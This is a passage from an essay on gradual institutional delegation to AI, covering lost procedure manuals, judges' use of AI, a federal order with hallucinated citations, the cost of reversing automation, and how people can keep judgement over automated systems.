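Each small step also makes the old instructions slightly less accurate. An office that automates a whole job at once can keep a manual describing how people did it until then. If it automates the job in ten steps over ten years, the old manual describes forms and rules that have since changed, and nobody has had a reason to write a new one. When employees adopt tools informally, it may also be unclear which past decisions AI influenced. The Tribune reported that about 74 per cent of the AI-using owners in the Goldman Sachs survey had no formal policy on employees' use of AI.

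An institution that has lost its manual may be able to borrow one from another that still does the work by hand, but widespread delegation removes that option. Software can keep more complete records than people do, because it can store the facts of every case, the output and the date. These records would help with redress, since staff could find and reconsider the decisions a faulty system had made. They would be less useful in place of a manual, because a list of inputs and outcomes doesn't tell a new assessor how to weigh conflicting evidence. An office could fill that gap by having staff update the manual every year and use it to decide some current cases.

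### Courts that use AI themselves

Legal force depends on judges who can recognise a faulty decision, and many American judges now use AI in their own work. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 502 federal judges, of whom 112 replied. More than 60 per cent of respondents had used an AI tool in their judicial work, most commonly for legal research, but only 22.4 per cent did so weekly or daily. Some worried that their skills would atrophy, and 45.5 per cent said that court administrators had provided no AI training.

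State courts are less consistent. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that only 10 to 12 per cent of 135 San Diego County judges answered one survey, and that several who had tried AI stopped using it because it produced inaccurate information. Those judges could easily go back because they had never stopped doing the research themselves. But heavy caseloads put pressure on judges to use AI, with some handling more than 100 cases in a morning.

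Sahoo's argument about lost capacity is most worrying when applied to overseers. Procedures for challenging automated decisions need people who can audit and judge those decisions, and Sahoo argues that the procedures will work worst when society needs them most. In Sahoo's simulation, the usual safeguards delay the point of no return to 25–35 years away but never prevent it. The simulation is weak evidence, but oversight does depend on human expertise. A competent court can still check an institution that has lost its own experts, but if the court loses its expertise, the check on every institution under it weakens.

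A case in Mississippi shows both the danger and the best reply to it. In July 2025 a federal judge, Henry Wingate, temporarily blocked a state ban on diversity programmes. His order cited a court decision that did not exist, named the wrong parties and misquoted the law. He replaced it after the state's lawyers pointed out the errors, according to MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use*. He later explained that a law clerk had used AI to help draft it. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit appeals court removed him from the case and cancelled a later injunction, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). The court called his errors "extraordinarily grave", according to Overley's *'Grave Errors'* (2026).

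Courts have opposing lawyers with a reason to look for mistakes and a higher court to review them, protections that most offices lack. Both worked here because people read and checked the order. An invented citation is also the easiest kind of error to prove. A judge who let software decide which arguments deserved attention might not leave such an obvious mistake.

These protections weaken if everyone uses similar tools. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis both have contracts to supply AI to the federal courts, according to Wu's *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*. Learned Hand, a start-up, says that trial courts in ten states and the Michigan Supreme Court use its software. If a trial court and the court above it used the same tool, the higher court might repeat the trial court's mistake. Something similar happened on a small scale when a Louisiana lawyer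 asked Claude to correct a brief it had written, after a clerk found invented quotations in it. He filed the result without reading it, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), and the judge found seven quotations that were still false or misleading.

Some judges are restoring human work in their own courtrooms. On 30 November 2026, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel of Illinois barred lawyers from using AI during arguments and trials, according to The Straits Times' *US judge bars lawyers from using AI in her courtroom*. A lawyer had read a chatbot's answers to nearly all her questions from his phone, even after she told him to argue the case himself. She could impose the ban easily because she had clear authority and lawyers must qualify before they can appear in court. Professional licensing can preserve a supply of people able to work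 without AI, but only if the exams continue to test them without it.

Auditors and journalists could use AI to notice more failures. Canada's auditors estimated Phoenix's error rate from a sample, and with AI they might check every payment. A reporter might search thousands of official emails in a day. But an auditor who used the same model as the agency might approve the model's mistakes. Using another company's model would reduce that risk, and having people redo a sample of the decisions would reduce it further.

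Widespread delegation also makes automation harder to reverse through the courts. A lawsuit usually binds only the institution that loses it, so stopping forty institutions could take forty lawsuits. A legislature can stop them all with one statute, and Johnson and colleagues found that new laws banning a specific type of algorithm took far less time than court cases under existing law. Lawmakers can also act early, as the city of Somerville did when it barred its employees from using facial recognition. Once forty institutions depend on a system, however, a sudden ban would create the labour shortage in the example above, so the law would need to allow time for training.

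### The cost of going back, and the option of a better system

Small steps are usually cheap to undo. The Tribune reported that 73 per cent of the AI-using owners in the Goldman Sachs survey used free tools or spent less than $100 a month. These owners have almost no sunk cost. An institution that hands over one task at a time can also stop after the first bad result, but Canada gave up that option with its Phoenix pay system.

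This advantage shrinks when later steps rely on earlier ones. Suppose a firm automates ten tasks one after another, and each would cost $10,000 to take back separately. If every task uses the output of the one before it, taking back the first may mean changing all ten, at a cost of $100,000. By then the firm may also have fewer staff. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* links using AI in more functions, and investing more in changing operations around it, to falls in employment. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that reversal may become more expensive well before AI has taken over a whole job.

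Competition also affects the cost. A firm that returns to human work while its rivals stay automated may have higher costs than they do. If they all return together, none is at a disadvantage, but they all need staff at the same time. A law that set different deadlines for different firms could ease the staff shortage, but the first to comply would have higher costs until the others followed.

An institution can avoid most of these difficulties by replacing a failed system with a better one. It doesn't have to find assessors, revive a manual or accept a slower service. If the problem was inaccurate payments or late orders, a reliable replacement may be enough. Widespread adoption could make this kind of correction more common, because having several suppliers to choose from makes it easier to leave a bad one.

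Replacing one automated system with another does not return decisions on individual claims to the people who used to make them, and they lose more practice while the new system runs. A series of increasingly accurate systems would not reassure those who worry about gradual disempowerment, because their concern is how much influence people have.

But people can keep some judgement over the system itself. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* compares delegating to AI with electing representatives. Citizens don't write the laws, but they remain in charge as long as they can understand, criticise and replace those who do. Similarly, managers who can say what a good decision is, test two systems against that standard and reject both still control the work in an important sense. To do that, they need people who can judge cases without relying on either system. An institution would need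 some such people, though far fewer than it would need to take all the work back.
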